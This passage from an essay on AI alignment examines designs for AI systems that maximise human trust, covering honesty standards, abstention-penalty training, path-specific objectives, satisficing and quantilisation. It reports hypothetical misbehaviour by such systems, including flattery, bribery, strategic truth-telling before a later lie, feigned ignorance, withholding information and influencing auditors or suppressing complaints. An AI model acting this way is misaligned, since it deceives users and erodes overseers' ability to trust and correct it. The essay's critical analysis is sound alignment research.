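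Neither rule prevents an AI from misleading people with the truth. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) gives an example from earlier work on lying. John asks his new girlfriend, Mary, whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend that week. She replies that her ex has had glandular fever for the past two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Evans and colleagues would like AI to avoid such answers too, but consider this broader standard too vague to enforce. As a partial remedy, they suggest asking a truthful AI whether a trusted third party would consider its last statement misleading. This could work well, provided people think to ask.

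Nejati-Mehr and colleagues offer a more demanding definition. On their account, an act is honest towards someone to the extent that it gives them objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever they are doing together. Objective reasons are those that a fully informed and well-meaning bystander would consider. Mary's answer is dishonest by this standard, because such a bystander would not advise John to rely on her. Strategic delusion is also dishonest, because the sincere statement is part of a larger plan to deceive.

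They also describe a woman who is helpful and truthful to her victim for a long time so that she can steal all his money. Each act looks honest on its own, but her plan makes it dishonest. The same would be true of a trust-maximiser that told the truth for years while preparing to lie once nobody could catch it. That judgement is right, but enforcing it would require knowing the AI's plans.

The honesty requirement is also circular. The designers added it to the goal because they couldn't define which trust was worth having. But if honesty means giving people objective reasons for trust, the designers need to know what counts as a good reason for trust before they can apply the requirement.

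What honesty requires also depends on the speaker's role. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues point out that a therapist can keep her personal beliefs to herself without being uncooperative, because sharing them wouldn't serve the purpose of the conversation. A friend who did the same might be hiding something. Nobody has settled which role a chatbot has, so a trust-maximiser could adopt whichever one lets it withhold the most.

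Developers can at least train a model to admit ignorance. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave small language models 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ expects $p-\lambda(1-p)$ points from answering, so it should answer only if

$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=1$ it should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with $\lambda=20$ when it is more than about 95% sure.

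On logic puzzles, a model trained without a penalty got about 15% of its answers wrong and almost never declined to answer. With a penalty of $\lambda=1$, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the model declined about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones. With $\lambda=20$, it declined every puzzle. On competition mathematics, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model declined about a third of the problems.

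Just telling a model about the penalty had much less effect. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, the option to abstain and warned them that a wrong answer could cost up to 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong. At the highest penalty, a model that is right 90% of the time averages $0.9-0.1\times100=-9.1$ points per question, so it would score better by always abstaining.

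This training deals fairly well with one kind of dishonesty, guessing while sounding certain. But it needs an answer key, and there is none for whether a user owes his sister an apology. Evans and colleagues also point out that an AI that says nothing perfectly satisfies both of their definitions, and the model that declined every puzzle illustrates this. A trust-maximiser could use this by claiming ignorance whenever the true answer would upset someone.

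### Removing the incentive to influence trust

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call things *delicate* if they are hard to define and easy to manipulate. They suggest that designers can remove the AI's incentive to influence a delicate thing instead of specifying what it should be like. Political beliefs are one of their examples, and trust seems to qualify too.

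The method works by changing how the AI evaluates its options. Let $U$ be its reward, $a$ an action and $Z_a$ the level of trust that would result from that action. An ordinary AI chooses $a$ to maximise the expected value of $U(a,Z_a)$. A *path-specific objective* replaces this with

$$U(a,Z_{\bar a}),$$

where $Z_{\bar a}$ is the trust that would have resulted from some default action $\bar a$. The AI plans as though its choice had no effect on trust, so it has no reason to use trust as a means to anything.

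Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. If the person's position is delicate, the agent evaluates its plans as though the person will stay on the path, so pushing gains it nothing and it goes the long way round. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way.

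The method can't repair a trust-maximiser directly. If the reward is trust, then $U(a,Z_{\bar a})$ is just $Z_{\bar a}$, which is the same for every action, so the AI has no reason to prefer one action to another. The designers would have to give it another goal, such as curing patients, and treat trust as delicate. A medical AI would then have no reason to flatter patients so that they would follow its later advice. It would also have no reason to show them its record for that purpose, even if they distrusted it unfairly.

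This approach, unlike a ban on all influence, lets the AI affect trust as a side effect. That is safe only if side effects are unlikely to be harmful, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*. They tested the method on a simulated recommender system whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations changed users' preferences somewhat.

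Trust may well be unstable in this sense. If the AI's new goal were user satisfaction, it would still flatter people, because they enjoy flattery whether or not it raises their trust, and their trust would rise anyway. The designers also have to decide what counts as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues left users' loyalty out in the recommender test because they assumed that building loyalty through good service is fine. A companion chatbot designed the same way could still try to influence people's loyalty by any means it found. Finally, someone has to estimate what people's trust would have been under the default action. This generally can't be determined by experiment over several steps, so the estimate depends on a simulation or further assumptions.

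### Stopping at enough trust

Von Wendt's condition about over-optimisation suggests keeping the goal but pursuing it less hard. An AI that *satisfices* looks for any option that is good enough instead of the best one. This would remove the pressure to turn 99% trust into 99.9%, but it doesn't exclude bad ways of reaching the threshold. In the invented table of strategies, honest help scored 0.60, bribery 0.63 and flattery 0.80. If 0.60 is enough, all three are acceptable, and the AI may choose whichever is easiest. If it maximises its chance of reaching 0.60, it may go to extreme lengths to become slightly more certain.

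*Quantilisation* gives a more precise limit. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents it as Jessica Taylor's idea for cases where a goal leaves out something the AI's operators care about. For example, an AI told to make money on the stock market might not account for whether it caused a crash. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution, such as how often human advisers take each action. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction $q$, and picks one of these at random, with probability proportional to how common it is.

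No option becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If $c$ is the harm an option does, and is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c]\le\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c].$$

Suppose human advisers do something seriously manipulative in one conversation in 10,000. A quantiliser that picks from the top 10% ($q = 0.1$) will do so in at most one in 1,000, however much trust the manipulation would win. A maximiser would manipulate whenever that scored highest. Quantilisers "trade some capability in exchange for greater safety" (*explained simply quantilizers*, LessWrong), and designers can choose $q$ according to how much risk they accept.

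This protects well against strategies that almost no human adviser would try, such as drugging a city, but much less well against ordinary flattery. If advisers flatter people in 20% of conversations, the bound for the top 10% is 0.2/0.1, or 200%, so all the most trusted options might be flattering ones. Small risks also add up. If one conversation in 1,000 were manipulative, an AI that held ten million conversations a day could manipulate people 10,000 times a day.

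### Aiming at trustworthiness

All these repairs except the path-specific objective keep trust as part of the goal. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that trust is the wrong aim for institutions. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, she said that people need to place their trust well, by trusting the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy. More trust does not help if it goes to liars. She also criticised performance indicators that organisations choose because they are easy to measure, since these can distort the work they are supposed to monitor.

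Giacomo Zanotti has recently made a similar case about AI. He argues that trust depends on many contextual and non-rational factors that may have little to do with whether a system is trustworthy (abstract reproduced in OwnYourAI's *AI systems should be trustworthy, not trusted*). He concludes that responsible designers should aim to build trustworthy systems rather than to win trust, and let people trust them or not.

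The main advantage of this approach is that the AI's score no longer depends directly on anyone's state of mind. If designers measured trustworthiness by correct answers and disclosed errors, a chatbot that flattered its users into trusting it more would not raise its score.

Trust is less certain to follow. The shelf-picking robot that asked for help gained trust, but flattering chatbots did too, so a trustworthy AI with a flattering competitor might lose most of its users.

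A defender of the trust-maximiser can fairly reply that trustworthiness needs a definition too. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), based on discussions among the heads of interdisciplinary institutes at George Washington University, finds no widespread agreement on what "trustworthy AI" means. It attributes this to differences between worldviews rather than a technical gap that more research could fill. In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (2024), Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati want the term to capture the ethical and value-laden aspects of how people design and use AI. Mitja Kara, writing for an AI ethics institute in Munich, warns that trustworthiness can become "a checklist or branding tool". Anyone writing such a checklist has to list the values that matter, a task von Wendt had hoped trust would make unnecessary.

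The reply shows that trustworthiness is also hard to define, but it doesn't show that trustworthiness is as dangerous a target as trust. An AI with a faulty definition of trustworthiness will exploit the faults, but it has less reason to make the public worse at noticing them. Some parts of trustworthiness, such as accuracy on questions with known answers, are also easy for outsiders to check. Trustworthiness is less of an improvement if human auditors assign the score, because the AI then has a reason to influence them. Still, a few auditors with good tools are probably easier to protect from manipulation than eight billion people.

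Angel (2026), in *The Legal Life of Trust*, criticises governance that treats trustworthiness as a property of an AI system rather than of the corporation behind it. Audits and safety benchmarks then examine how the system performs instead of how the company behaves. A company with an excellent model could pass them all and still sell its users' private information.

Designers could keep some of what von Wendt liked about trust by measuring it without rewarding the AI for it. A sudden fall in trust might then reveal a problem that their definition of trustworthiness had missed, and the AI would have no direct incentive to hide it. But if the designers kept adjusting the AI until people stopped complaining, they would be selecting for trust again, and might end up with an AI that had learned to prevent complaints.
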